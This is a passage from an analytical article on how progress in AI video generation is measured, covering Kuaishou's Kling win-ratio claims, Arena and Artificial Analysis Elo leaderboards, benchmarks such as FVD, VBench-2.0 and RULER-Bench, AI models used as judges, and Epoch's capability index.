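|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 | Image-to-video | Kling 1.5 | 195% | 66–74% |
| Kling 2.0 | Image-to-video | Veo 2 | 182% | 65–73% |
| Kling 2.0 | Image-to-video | Runway Gen-4 | 178% | 64–72% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Text-to-video | Seedance 1.0 mini | 285% | 74–82% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Text-to-video | Veo 3 Fast | 212% | 68–76% |
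| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Text-to-video | Seedance 1.0 | 160% | 62–69% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Image-to-video | Seedance 1.0 mini | 208% | 68–76% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Image-to-video | Veo 3 Fast | 289% | 74–83% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Image-to-video | Seedance 1.0 | 164% | 62–70% |

The first few rows don't show a trend, because the 195% figure compares Kling with an earlier version of itself and the 182% figure compares it with a Google model. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that Kling's progress slowed. To measure progress from 1.6 to 2.0 to 2.5, Kuaishou would have had to test each version against the one before, or all of them against the same rival.

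### What blinding fixes, and what the developer still chooses

A judge who knows which clip comes from their employer's new model may favour it without meaning to, and some people tend to pick the clip on the left. Ding, Yu and colleagues dealt with both problems in the Vorch-Human test by removing the models' names and randomising the left-right order of the videos. A watermark or familiar visual style can still identify a model, but a blind comparison on identical prompts is much better evidence than a showreel. The developer makes most of the other decisions, which can change the result a great deal.

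The choice of prompts can change who wins a side-by-side test. In the Kling-Avatar test against HeyGen, a commercial rival, Kling scored 1.37 overall, where a score above 1 favors Kling. It scored 2.90 on singing, 1.22 on Chinese speech and 0.79 on English speech. Without falsifying any votes, Kuaishou could have got a lead of almost three to one by testing only songs, or a loss to HeyGen by testing only English speech.

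The choice of rival matters about as much. In text-to-video, Kling 2.5 Turbo scored 285% against Seedance 1.0 mini but 160% against the full Seedance 1.0. Veo 3 Fast is also a lighter version of Google's model, and the release gives no ratio against the full Veo 3. Comparing with lighter models is arguably reasonable, since Kuaishou was selling the Turbo model on price (25 credits for a five-second 1080p clip, down from 35 for Kling 2.1) and a customer might well compare it with other cheap models. But a headline that quoted only the 285% would mislead anyone choosing among the best models.

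Settings are easier to handle fairly, provided that the developer publishes them. *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transfers one person's movements to another character, compared every system at 1080p and the same clip length, with each rival's officially recommended settings. Some differences remain even then. OmniHuman-1 didn't accept written instructions, so in the Kling-Avatar test the judges could only rate how well the sound controlled its body movements. Pandaily names the mode used for Kling 1.6 but not the one used for Kling 1.5. If Kling 1.5 ran at a lower resolution, sharper pictures might explain some of the votes for 1.6.

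The score also depends on who the judges are. Professionals may notice faults in lighting or camera movement that ordinary viewers would miss, and forgive others that ordinary viewers would hate. The way a developer combines the judges' votes matters too. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the new model in every case, independently of the others, and never declares a tie. Counting individual votes gives a score of 150%. Taking the majority of three judges gives the new model 64.8% of the cases and a score of 184%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The majority rule would make no difference if all three judges always agreed, so its real effect lies somewhere between these two cases.

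Very high scores depend on very few votes. Kling-MotionControl scored 16.25 against Runway's Act-Two in a test with 150 cases. No combination of 150 labels gives that score, so some cases seem to have dropped out of the count, perhaps because a model failed or the judges split three ways. A result of 126 good, 4 same and 4 bad would give 16.25. Changing two of the bad labels to good would raise the score to 22, but the win rate would rise only from 95.5% to 97%.

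The developer also decides which results to publish. In the Kling 2.0 release, a Kuaishou executive said that the company's new video and image models had "consistently ranked No.1 in the industry" in internal tests, but the release gives figures only for image-to-video comparisons with two rivals. It lists wins over Midjourney V7 and two other image models without giving any ratios.

Reporting only the best result can make equally good models look different. If a company tested its model against ten equally good rivals, using 150 cases for each and with no ties, its best score would typically be around 129%. That is well short of 182%, so picking the luckiest result probably doesn't explain Kling's lead over Veo 2. Picking favourable prompts or a weaker version of a rival could have a much larger effect, as the HeyGen and Seedance scores show.

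A developer can also choose between kinds of test. *ContentV* (2025) reports that its model scored lower than the rival Wan2.1 on VBench, an automated test of video quality, but that five human judges preferred it. The Kling team's technical reports also include unflattering scores, such as the 0.79 and the 0.80, which makes them more informative than the company's press releases.

### Specifications instead of percentages

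Kuaishou's more recent launch announcements have dropped the ratios. Its *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026) promotes clips of up to 15 seconds, speech in several languages and scenes with multiple shots, and describes quality in phrases such as "photorealistic output". Kling 4.0 followed on 15 October 2026 with clips of up to 30 seconds, up to 15 reference items (pictures, videos, characters and voices) and up to 10 keyframes, the still images that fix how a clip should look at chosen moments. 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, reports these details and claims of steadier motion, but no percentage against Kling 3.0 or a rival. TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) likewise describes an image model launched in November by its resolution and its ability to make 10 coordinated pictures at once.

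The change affects launches more than research. The Kling-MotionControl report, which includes GSB scores, came out in March 2026, a month after Kling 3.0.

Kuaishou may have had commercial reasons for not publishing a direct comparison, since a company that is trying to catch up has less to gain from one. 杨 reports in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that by September 2026 many creators had made ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 their first choice. New functions are also hard to test against an old model. If Kling 3.0 can generate dialogue and the baseline can't, judges aren't comparing two attempts at the same task.

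Kling 1.6 offered clips of 5 or 10 seconds, so the maximum length of a single clip has tripled since December 2024, to 30 seconds. Customers can check a specification like this themselves, but a listed feature may not be available yet. The official description of Kling 4.0 in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026) marks HDR output, which preserves more detail in bright and dark areas, as "coming soon". The option to extend a clip to two minutes had not yet been released at the full launch in October.

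A longer maximum clip length doesn't show how often the model produces 30 good seconds. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型*, a November 2026 review of Kling 4.0 and three rivals, set out to find which model most reliably delivers a usable clip when failed attempts are counted. The reviewers spent 100 yuan on only a few videos. If developers published the share of attempts on a fixed list of prompts that give a usable clip, customers could work out what each usable clip would cost.

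## Public voting leaderboards for AI video

An arena is a website that collects blind votes between two models' outputs. The developer doesn't control the choice of prompts, rivals or judges, whereas Kuaishou chose all three for its own tests of Kling. The two best-known arenas for AI video are Arena, called LMArena until early 2026, and the Video Arena run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both convert votes into ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate.

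### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote on Arena's website by typing a prompt or uploading a picture and then choosing between clips from two anonymous models, as Arena explained when it added video voting to the site in January 2026. Visitors supply the prompts as well as judging the clips, so the mix of prompts depends on who visits. The site grew out of Chatbot Arena, which researchers at UC Berkeley launched to compare chatbots, according to Contrary Research. Its first video leaderboards, in August 2025, used votes from the chat service Discord, where people could also vote on clips that someone else had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the resulting clips, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

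Artificial Analysis used to count public votes too, but its text-to-video board now counts only votes from people the firm has screened, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm also writes the prompts, 1,000 for video with sound and 500 for silent video. They are spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and live-action film, and ten capabilities, such as physics and lip sync. Judges can't vote until each clip has played for eight seconds. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and if a judge fails these checks, the firm throws out every vote from that session.

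Arena's votes show what its visitors like when they make their own videos. Artificial Analysis controls the comparison more tightly, but it also chooses which uses to include and gives judges short hints about what to look for.

Both sites fit all the votes at once with a Bradley–Terry model. Arena gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear very often, so that popular models don't dominate the fit. Both sites also calculate margins of error, which cover chance variation from the limited number of votes but not changes in who votes or what they ask for. Artificial Analysis warns that its margins may be slightly too narrow, because they treat every vote as independent even when one person casts many.

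The two sites also treat sound differently. Artificial Analysis has separate boards for clips with and without sound, and evens out the loudness so that no model wins by being louder. Arena puts everything on one board, where Google's Veo 3 and the cheaper Veo 3 Fast each appear twice, with sound and without. In May 2026 the versions with sound had ratings of about 1345 and the silent ones about 1252, if the entries are matched to the order of names on a later copy of the board. That gap implies that viewers would choose the version with sound 63% of the time. A developer could apparently gain over 90 points on Arena by adding sound, without improving the picture.

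Sound can change which of two models comes first. In spring 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 tied at 1211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. HappyHorse led by 84 points on the firm's silent board, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 62%. Seedance led by 22 points on Arena's mixed board in May.

### A year of top ratings

Saved copies of Arena's text-to-video board show the top rating over just more than a year. LMArena (2025) and LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) are the two earliest, and Arena (2026) is the first under the new name. The June figures come from Agentpedia, a blog that reproduced the board. Copies up to May give only the models' makers, but later lists make it fairly clear which models were meant.

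| Date | Source | Leader | Top rating | Change | Implied win rate over previous leader | Lead over Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov 2025 | LMArena | Google (Veo 3.1) | 1382 ± 18 | | | 23 |
| 10 Dec 2025 | LMArena | Google (Veo 3.1) | 1382 ± 14 | 0 | 50% | 26 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Arena | Google (Veo 3.1) | 1370 ± 14 | −12 | 48% | 0 |
| 6 Mar 2026 | Arena | Google (Veo 3.1) | 1381 ± 16 | +11 | 52% | 14 |
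| 12 May 2026 | Arena | ByteDance (Seedance 2.0) | 1457 ± 9 | +76 | 61% | 89 |
| 10 June 2026 | Agentpedia | Gemini Omni Flash | 1527 ± 14 | +70 | 60% | Not given |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Arena | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1541 | +14 | 52% | 173 |

The top rating hardly changed for almost four months. In January, it was 1370 in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026) and 1379 in another copy of the leaderboard that LMArena published nine days later.

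A change can be tested against chance by comparing it with the combined margin of error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. This is approximate here because successive copies share many of the same votes. Between January and March the top rating rose by 11 points, within the combined margin of about 21. Between March and May it rose by 76, far outside the margin of about 18. The rise to June is also far outside the margin. The December copy gives no margins, but the rise to December was 14 points, no bigger than the margin on the June rating alone.

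The May jump came entirely from two new models, Seedance 2.0 with 1457 points and HappyHorse with 1435. The best older model, from Google, had 1372, which was 63 points below HappyHorse. Artificial Analysis found a similar gap using different judges and prompts. On its leaderboard for video with sound, the two new models were 112 points ahead of the next model, Kling 3.0 Omni. Arena's particular mix of voters is therefore unlikely to explain the jump.

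The June jump is less certain. Gemini Omni Flash led Seedance 2.0 by 61 points then, but it had only 2,649 votes. By December the lead had shrunk to 31 points, which lowered its predicted win rate from 59% to 54%.

Arena's current page also describes MiniMax H3, the best open model, as having "95% of the frontier score", based on 1,456 points against the leader's 1,541. Percentages of Elo ratings are meaningless, but an 85-point gap implies that voters would choose the leader 62% of the time.

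### Why this isn't a yearly rate

The top rating rose by 159 points between November 2025 and December 2026, or about 152 a year. But the rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. It was slightly negative from November to March, about 555 points a year from March to June, and about 29 from June to December.

The rating scale also shifts over time. Seedance 2.0 rose from 1457 in May to 1480 in December under the same name. That 23-point rise is larger than the increase in the top rating between June and December.

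One possible reason is that the pool of opponents changes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each video model has a single strength that applies against every opponent, but people's preferences are more complicated. Suppose a video model easily beats silent ones because its clips have sound. As more models with sound join the board, it has this advantage in fewer matchups, and its rating may fall even though its clips are as good as before. Another model's rating might rise for a similar reason.

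Comparing each leader's rating with that of the same older model on the same day reduces this problem. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro is a convenient choice because its rating was 1368 in both May and December. The best model's lead over it grew from 23 points in November 2025 to 89 in May and 173 in December. These leads correspond to predicted win rates of 53%, 63% and 73%. This is probably the fairest summary of the year's progress on Arena.

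However, the 73% prediction is indirect. OpenAI closed Sora's API in September, and Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). The two models were probably never compared directly on Arena, so the prediction relies on votes comparing them with other models.

The voters also changed during the year. Arena began including votes from its website on 21 January. In the next six days the board gained nearly 29,000 votes, about five times as many as between 10 December and 12 January. Sora 2 Pro rose by 14 points that week and the top Google rating fell by 9, which turned Google's 23-point lead into a tie. Chance could explain a shift of that size, but so could new voters with different prompts.

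Artificial Analysis has shifted its whole scale by changing the model it fixes at 1000 points from Seedance 1.5 Pro to Kling 3.0. Kling had 1072 points on the old scale, so this change alone would have lowered Veo 3.1 by 72 points. Veo 3.1 has 1084 points in *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, a copy of the leaderboard from around August 2026, and 1028 in a later copy, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. It fell by only 56 points, so it gained 16 relative to Kling, which must come from changes in the votes or the pool.

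Artificial Analysis also retires prompts that no longer distinguish between models. This keeps the leaderboard useful for choosing a model today, but models from different years may have been tested on quite different prompts.

### Two boards, two answers

Grok Imagine 1.0 led Artificial Analysis' text-to-video and image-to-video boards when it came out in early 2026, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. On Arena's text-to-video board of 27 January, it was fourth. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Grok was only 13 points behind Arena's leader, its own rating had a margin of 12 points, and Arena gave its possible rank as anywhere from first to seventh. Arena's entry was also the 480p version, according to its changelog, although Grok could produce 720p, and sharper clips might have won a few more votes.

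By 12 May the model had dropped to eighth on Arena because better models had joined the leaderboard. Its rating was still 1357, so viewers liked it about as much as before.

Runway's case is harder to explain. When the company announced Gen-4.5 in December 2025, it cited 1,247 Elo points and first place on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video board. Arena added the model on 2 March 2026 and four days later ranked it 18th, with 1,214 points, 167 behind the leader. At that gap, Gen-4.5 would be expected to win 28% of votes against the leader.

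The scores of 1,247 and 1,214 come from different scales, so the 33-point difference between them is meaningless. Some of the models ranked above Gen-4.5 on Arena had sound, which helps there, and some were newer. These differences don't fully explain its fall in rank, because the silent versions of Veo 3, an older model, also scored about 40 points more than Gen-4.5. The two sites' voters or prompts must have favoured different things, or the sites must have run Gen-4.5 with different settings. Runway's claim could have been accurate in December and still have been of little help to an Arena user choosing a model.

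### Private testing

The best-known criticism of arenas, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), concerns chatbots. It reported that LMArena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all voting data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which makes competing models.

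Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even if all are equally good, because some get lucky votes. With a margin of error of 14 points on each rating, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 11 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 14 points. That could easily change which model ranks first when scores are close, but it is much too small to explain Seedance 2.0's lead in May.

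Access to voting data may matter more. A company with thousands of real prompts and votes can train its next model on what the voters like. The model will then win more votes, but it may not be better for people with other tastes.

LMArena replied that every developer could submit models for testing before release, and that it published scores only for versions the developer later released. It also disputed the paper's figures on open models. A company that can afford to build 27 versions still has an advantage, though later votes on the released model should gradually correct a score that started too high by luck.

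Arena has changed some of its rules since then. In July 2025 it introduced the weighting that reduces the influence of frequently shown models. In September it began marking the scores of models that had first appeared anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release. Gemini Omni Flash carried this mark in June 2026, and its shrinking lead over Seedance 2.0 shows why the warning is useful. Companies can still test in private. When Arena opened video voting on the web, it told visitors they might see an unreleased model under a codename.

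### Are video models levelling off?

In October 2025 Justine Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *There is no God Tier video model* that progress on public benchmarks was "beginning to plateau" (Moore, 2025). Moore compared this with old master painting, where choosing between two painters became a matter of taste once portraits looked convincingly real. Moore expected models to specialise and still hoped for further improvement.

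Moore has a stake in the argument. The post calls specialisation "great for startups" and ends by inviting founders of video companies to get in touch. a16z had also helped fund LMArena, whose rankings the post cites as evidence.

The votes over the next few months were consistent with Moore's view, as the best rating was no higher in March 2026 than in November. The rating probably stayed flat because nobody had released a much better model. Voters could still see improvements in the spring, when Seedance 2.0's lead over the best older model in May gave it a predicted win rate of 62%. No new model should have been able to win by that much if clips had already become so realistic that voters could see little difference.

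Moore's main evidence, that the newly released Sora 2 ranked below Veo 3 on LMArena, was also weak. The ranking shows that OpenAI hadn't caught up with Google, but it is little help in judging how fast OpenAI's models were improving. On Arena's board in May 2026, Sora 2 was 269 points above the original Sora, a predicted win rate of 82%. Judging by Veo 3, sound may account for about a third of that gap, but the rest is still a large improvement.

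The prediction about specialisation has been more accurate. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* reports that in the summer of 2026 Gemini Omni Flash led Arena's video generation leaderboard, but Seedance 2.0 beat it by 30 points on the video editing leaderboard.

Signs of levelling off are stronger now than when Moore wrote. On Artificial Analysis' autumn board for image-to-video with sound, the top seven models, from five companies, are within 19 points of each other, and each has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points. Seedance 2.5 is only 17 points above Seedance 2.0 there, and 7 points above it on Arena, a lead that predicts a 51% win rate.

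Rivals can improve together, so close scores between them don't prove that progress has stopped. But Seedance 2.5 is a new generation, and voters barely prefer it to the same company's previous model. Either it makes only slightly better clips or its improvements don't show up in this kind of comparison. Artificial Analysis shows voters ten-second clips at no more than 1080p, so the votes don't measure whether a model can now produce 30 good seconds or 4K footage.

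Ratings can't separate these explanations, because a 50–50 vote between two models has several possible causes. Their clips may look almost the same, or they may differ in ways that divide people, such as better motion in one and better lighting in the other. Asking many people to judge each pair of clips would help. If most of them agree on a winner within each pair, and the two models win different pairs, then voters still see plenty of differences. If people split evenly on almost every pair, either they can't see much difference or they have different tastes. Asking the same people again a week later would help to tell which, since someone with a real preference should usually make the same choice twice. Arena can't run the first check on its ordinary votes, because only the person who wrote each prompt now votes on the result. Artificial Analysis could, because it uses fixed prompts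 and screened judges.

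## Scored tests of what a video gets right

A scored test checks whether a video meets a stated requirement, such as "the river turns from blue to brown". A vote between two clips shows which one people prefer, but not whether either matches the prompt. The score depends on which requirements are chosen and on who or what checks them.

### Fréchet Video Distance

Early research on video models relied heavily on the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* introduced in 2018. FVD compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones, and doesn't check them against stated requirements. A neural network trained to recognise actions turns each clip into a list of numbers, and FVD compares the averages of these numbers, and how they vary together, across the two sets. A lower score is better, and zero means that these statistics match.

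A 30% fall in FVD doesn't correspond to a fixed change in what a viewer sees. The formula in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives a squared distance, so halving the distance cuts the score by 75%, and a 30% lower score means a distance only 16% shorter. *Beyond FVD* (2024) proves that the measure breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Gains over several model generations therefore don't add up as ordinary distances would.

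FVD also misses some obvious faults. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found it "essentially blind" to clips that unrealistically repeat themselves. The paper also warned that even image compression settings can change the score, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### VBench and why it needed a successor

VBench uses 16 separate scores instead of a single number. According to *VBench++* (2024), they measure things like whether a subject keeps its identity, motion is smooth, the picture flickers and objects are in the right positions.

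By March 2025 many of these scores were approaching saturation, meaning that the best models were so near the maximum that the test could hardly separate them. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, argued that VBench mostly measured whether a video looked convincing. Their new test has 18 dimensions in five groups:

- human fidelity, such as correct anatomy and stable clothing
- controllability, such as following a plot or a camera instruction
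- creativity, such as variety and unusual combinations
- physics, including mechanics, heat, materials and 3D consistency
- common sense, such as food getting smaller when someone bites it

Each dimension has about 70 prompts. Specialised detectors look for deformed bodies and count objects, while AI models that can interpret video answer questions about most of the rest. For the river, the questions are whether it is mostly blue at the start, whether it is mostly brown at the end, and whether the colour changes.

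| Dimension | Sora | Kling 1.6 | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes stay the same | 98% | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| Human anatomy | 86% | 87% | 89% | 60% |
| Mechanics | 62% | 66% | 76% | 81% |
| Actions have real effects | 34% | 39% | 34% | 34% |
| Camera movement | 27% | 62% | 34% | 33% |
| Complex plot | 12% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Requested change to an object | 8% | 19% | 23% | 24% |

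Sora was nearly perfect at keeping clothes the same but almost always failed when a prompt asked for something to change. HunyuanVideo's clips looked impressive on VBench, but the model followed only a tenth of the complex plots. CogVideoX had weaker visual quality on VBench but the highest scores of the four models for mechanics and requested changes.

The physics scores partly depend on how the testers prepared the prompts. For every model except Sora, a separate tool first rewrote the prompts in more detail. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this helped the other three, because a prompt that describes what should happen leaves the model less to infer.

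### The Markup's dance test

Late in 2025, journalists from CalMatters and The Markup prompted four commercial models (Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3) to generate videos of nine dances, including the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, a Mexican folklórico dance and a bird dance of the Cahuilla people. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) explains the method. Each model had one attempt at each dance, for a total of 36 clips. A reviewer marked every clip as a pass or fail on six criteria, with help from a second reviewer when needed. For the cultural dances, dancers who knew them also checked the clips.

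None of the 36 clips showed the requested dance, but 35 showed somebody dancing, and 25 had no fault in the dancer's movement or appearance. The clips therefore score 0%, 97% or 69%, depending on whether the test requires the right dance, any dance or a believable dancer. A choreographer called Veo 3.1's attempt at an exercise from the Horton technique "staggeringly lifelike", although it showed the wrong movement. A voter who didn't know the exercise might well have preferred it to a clumsy but correct version.

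The test is small enough that a true success rate of up to about 8% could plausibly have produced zero successes in 36 clips, if every clip had the same independent chance of success. The journalists used text prompts only, so a model might do better with a picture or a video of the dance to copy. Step-by-step descriptions of the movements didn't help. The Markup also reports that faults were less frequent and less severe than in its first tests in late 2024, but it gives no figures for those tests, so the rate of improvement can't be calculated.

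### Newer models on newer tests

Some recent models do accept a video to copy. *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 813 cases in which the model receives pictures or clips and must take a particular thing from them, such as a person's face, a movement or a drawing style. Each case has a checklist for judging whether the right features reached the right place, and the checklists contain 12,172 items in all. The overall score averages faithfulness to the reference, adherence to the instructions and video quality. Seedance 2.5 came first with 72.7 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 72.4, Seedance 2.0 and Happy Horse 1.0 with 70.9 each, Gemini Omni with 70.8 and Kling 3.0 Omni with 68.6.

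Tests of reasoning and physics give lower scores. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on visual tasks such as solving a maze or untying a knot, and Seedance 2.0 scored highest, with 51.0. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes measurements from the video, and the best of eight models scored 57.8. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, and software can check this ratio without knowing the real size of the scene.

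The score of 51.0 partly reflects how VGI-Bench was designed, so it doesn't mean that the problem is halfway to solved. VGI-Bench tested each proposed task on several leading models and kept it only if at least one succeeded and at least one failed, which makes middling scores more likely. It also multiplies a score for completing the task by a score for obeying its rules, so a model that earned 70% on both would get 49%. *CRONOS* (2026) is stricter still, because a clip succeeds only if it passes every check. The best open model's clips did so 36% of the time on basic physics.

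The choice of task also affects how close the models appear. *ClayBench* (Kwan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a text and an opening picture and checked whether specific events happened on time and in the right place. MiniMax H3 scored 66, Seedance 2.0 67 and Kling 4.0 69. When the models also received a rough 3D animation of the scene to follow, they scored 71, 81 and 78 respectively. On the first scores alone, the three would seem almost equally capable, as they do from the close ratings at the top of the voting leaderboards.

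### The same test on two generations

Each benchmark has its own tasks and scoring, so a model's score of 51 on one can't be compared with its successor's 73 on another. Measuring a rate of improvement requires running the same test on two generations of one model family. VBench-2.0 included Kling 1.6 but not Kling 1.5, so it can't be used to check Kuaishou's 195% claim. Three other papers report scores for such pairs. The intervals in the table are the times between launch announcements.

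| Test | Models | Older score | Newer score | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 mazes, solved within ten tries | Veo 2 to Veo 3 | 14% | 78% | 5 |
| RULER-Bench, obeying rules | Veo 2 to Veo 3.1 | 25.5 | 48.9 | 10 |
| RULER-Bench, visual fidelity | Veo 2 to Veo 3.1 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 10 |
| RULER-Bench, obeying rules | Wan 2.1 to Wan 2.5 | 22.5 | 32.2 | 7 |
| OmniVBench, overall | Seedance 2.0 to 2.5 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 5.6 |

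The maze result comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, by Google DeepMind's own researchers (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). Software checked the paths, so the scoring didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but allowing ten tries is generous. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved only 14% of them on a single try would solve 78% within ten. Prompt wording also affects scores. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern in another task, its results with the best and worst prompts differed by 40 to 64 percentage points. A prompt that happened to suit the newer model could therefore exaggerate its lead.

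*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which was developed outside Google, tests models on videos whose outcome depends on an unstated rule, such as water settling at the same level in both arms of a U-shaped tube. Veo gained 23 points on obeying such rules and 12 on visual fidelity. However, it closed more of the gap to 100 on fidelity (48%) than on rules (31%).

Dividing the gains in rule scores by time gives about 28 points a year for Veo and 17 for Wan. Wan's progress was very uneven. Version 2.2 scored only one point higher than 2.1, but version 2.5 scored almost nine points higher than 2.2 about two months later. A rate based on the first gain would have badly underestimated the second.

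Seedance's total score rose by less than two points from version 2.0 to 2.5, which fits the voting results, where people barely preferred 2.5. Some individual scores changed more, in both directions. Version 2.5 scored five points higher at working from structural guides such as line drawings and storyboards, but on tasks that required it to follow or continue a story, its score for carrying out the remaining instructions fell from 85.5 to 72.7.

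### When the judge is another AI model

Most of these tests require answering questions about thousands of clips, which is slow and expensive for people to do. RULER-Bench uses OpenAI's o3 to answer about 6,500 checklist questions with good, medium or bad, worth 100, 50 or 0 points. To check o3's answers, the researchers had people answer 813 of the questions, covering 80 videos. o3 matched the human answers 85.1% of the time, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5 and between 67% and 76% for the other seven AI judges.

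At 85% agreement, o3 and the people differ on about one answer in seven. Disagreements in both directions partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions, but if o3 is one step too generous whenever they differ, the score rises by about 7.5 points, which is most of Wan's gain from 2.1 to 2.5. Switching to a more lenient judge could therefore raise the score of the same clips by nearly as much as a new generation of video model would.

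Other benchmarks report a correlation with human ratings instead. For OmniVBench it is between 0.78 and 0.86, depending on the part of the score. Correlation shows whether the judge and people tend to rate the same videos highly, so it is good evidence for a ranking. It is weak evidence for the level of a score, because a judge that scored every video ten points higher than people did would still have a perfect correlation.

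Rankings can change with the judge as well. *YoCausal* (2026) uses an AI model to sort its test videos by whether they show cause and effect, and tried three models for this. Between any two of the resulting rankings of video generators, roughly one pair of generators in six swapped places (a Kendall's tau of 0.67 to 0.69). The paper calls this robust, which seems fair for separating strong generators from weak ones but not for ranking close rivals. Similarly, the AI judge in *WorldJen* (2026) reproduced the three tiers that human judges had found but couldn't separate the models in the middle tier.

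Results depend on how testers put the question, even with the same judge. In *GenArena* (2026), a small AI model agreed with people's choices between two videos 57.0% of the time when it scored each video separately and 61.5% when it compared them directly. Guessing would give 50%.

AI judges also seem to be weakest at assessing physics, which the newer tests most need to measure. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos, but only 64.6% of those about physics. They therefore measure trajectories and angles directly. But their test still has an AI model first rate each clip's consistency from 0 to 100, and the physics score counts only if that rating is at least 80. A clip with perfect physics would get 97 points overall if its consistency were rated 80, but 12 if it were rated 79.

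A judge may also favour work by models from its own family. Kwan and colleagues worried about this because Claude and GPT models had built the 3D animations in their test, so they averaged the scores of two judges, one from each family. The average correlated at 0.89 with human ratings of the final videos.

Companies also withdraw the models used as judges. OpenAI is about to withdraw o3 and GPT-5, the two that agreed best with people on RULER-Bench. After that, anyone who adds a new video model to the test will need another judge, and will have to use it to score the old clips again for a fair comparison.

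## Capability indices and task time horizons for general models

Benchmarks for general models also saturate, most within one to three years according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, so no single test can cover the years from GPT-3.5 to today's models. Two groups outside the AI companies have built measures that cover a longer period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that also reviews AI companies' internal work, tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the hours they take a human.

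### How Epoch puts models and tests on one scale

The method comes from educational testing, where researchers call it item response theory. If two pupils sit different exams, their marks can't be compared directly. But if enough other pupils sat both exams, a statistician can work out which was harder and adjust for it. Epoch does the same with models and benchmarks. It fits a capability θ for each model, and a difficulty *b* and slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the real scores:

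P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The Elo formula has the same shape, with another model's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini (at its medium setting) has an index of 142.0. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mathematics competition problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.2 per index point, an invented value. The formula then puts their difficulties at 135.6 and 149.2, and predicts the scores of stronger models:

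| Model | Index | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (real scores) | 142 | 78% | 19% |
| 5 points higher (predicted) | 147 | 91% | 39% |
| 10 points higher (predicted) | 152 | 96% | 63% |

The formula also works at lower index values. For the smaller GPT-5 nano, which has an index of 138.8, it predicts a score of 11% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 8%.

The first five index points add 13 percentage points on one test and 20 on the other, and the next five add about 6 and 24. But every five-point step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 2.7 with this slope. A given difference in index points therefore means the same thing wherever the model started. Epoch AI says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

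Percentage differences in the index are not meaningful because its zero is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. Epoch chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 3% higher than GPT-6 Astra's 169, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 74 and 69, a difference of 7%.

### The pace rose by 90%, which isn't the same as models getting 90% better

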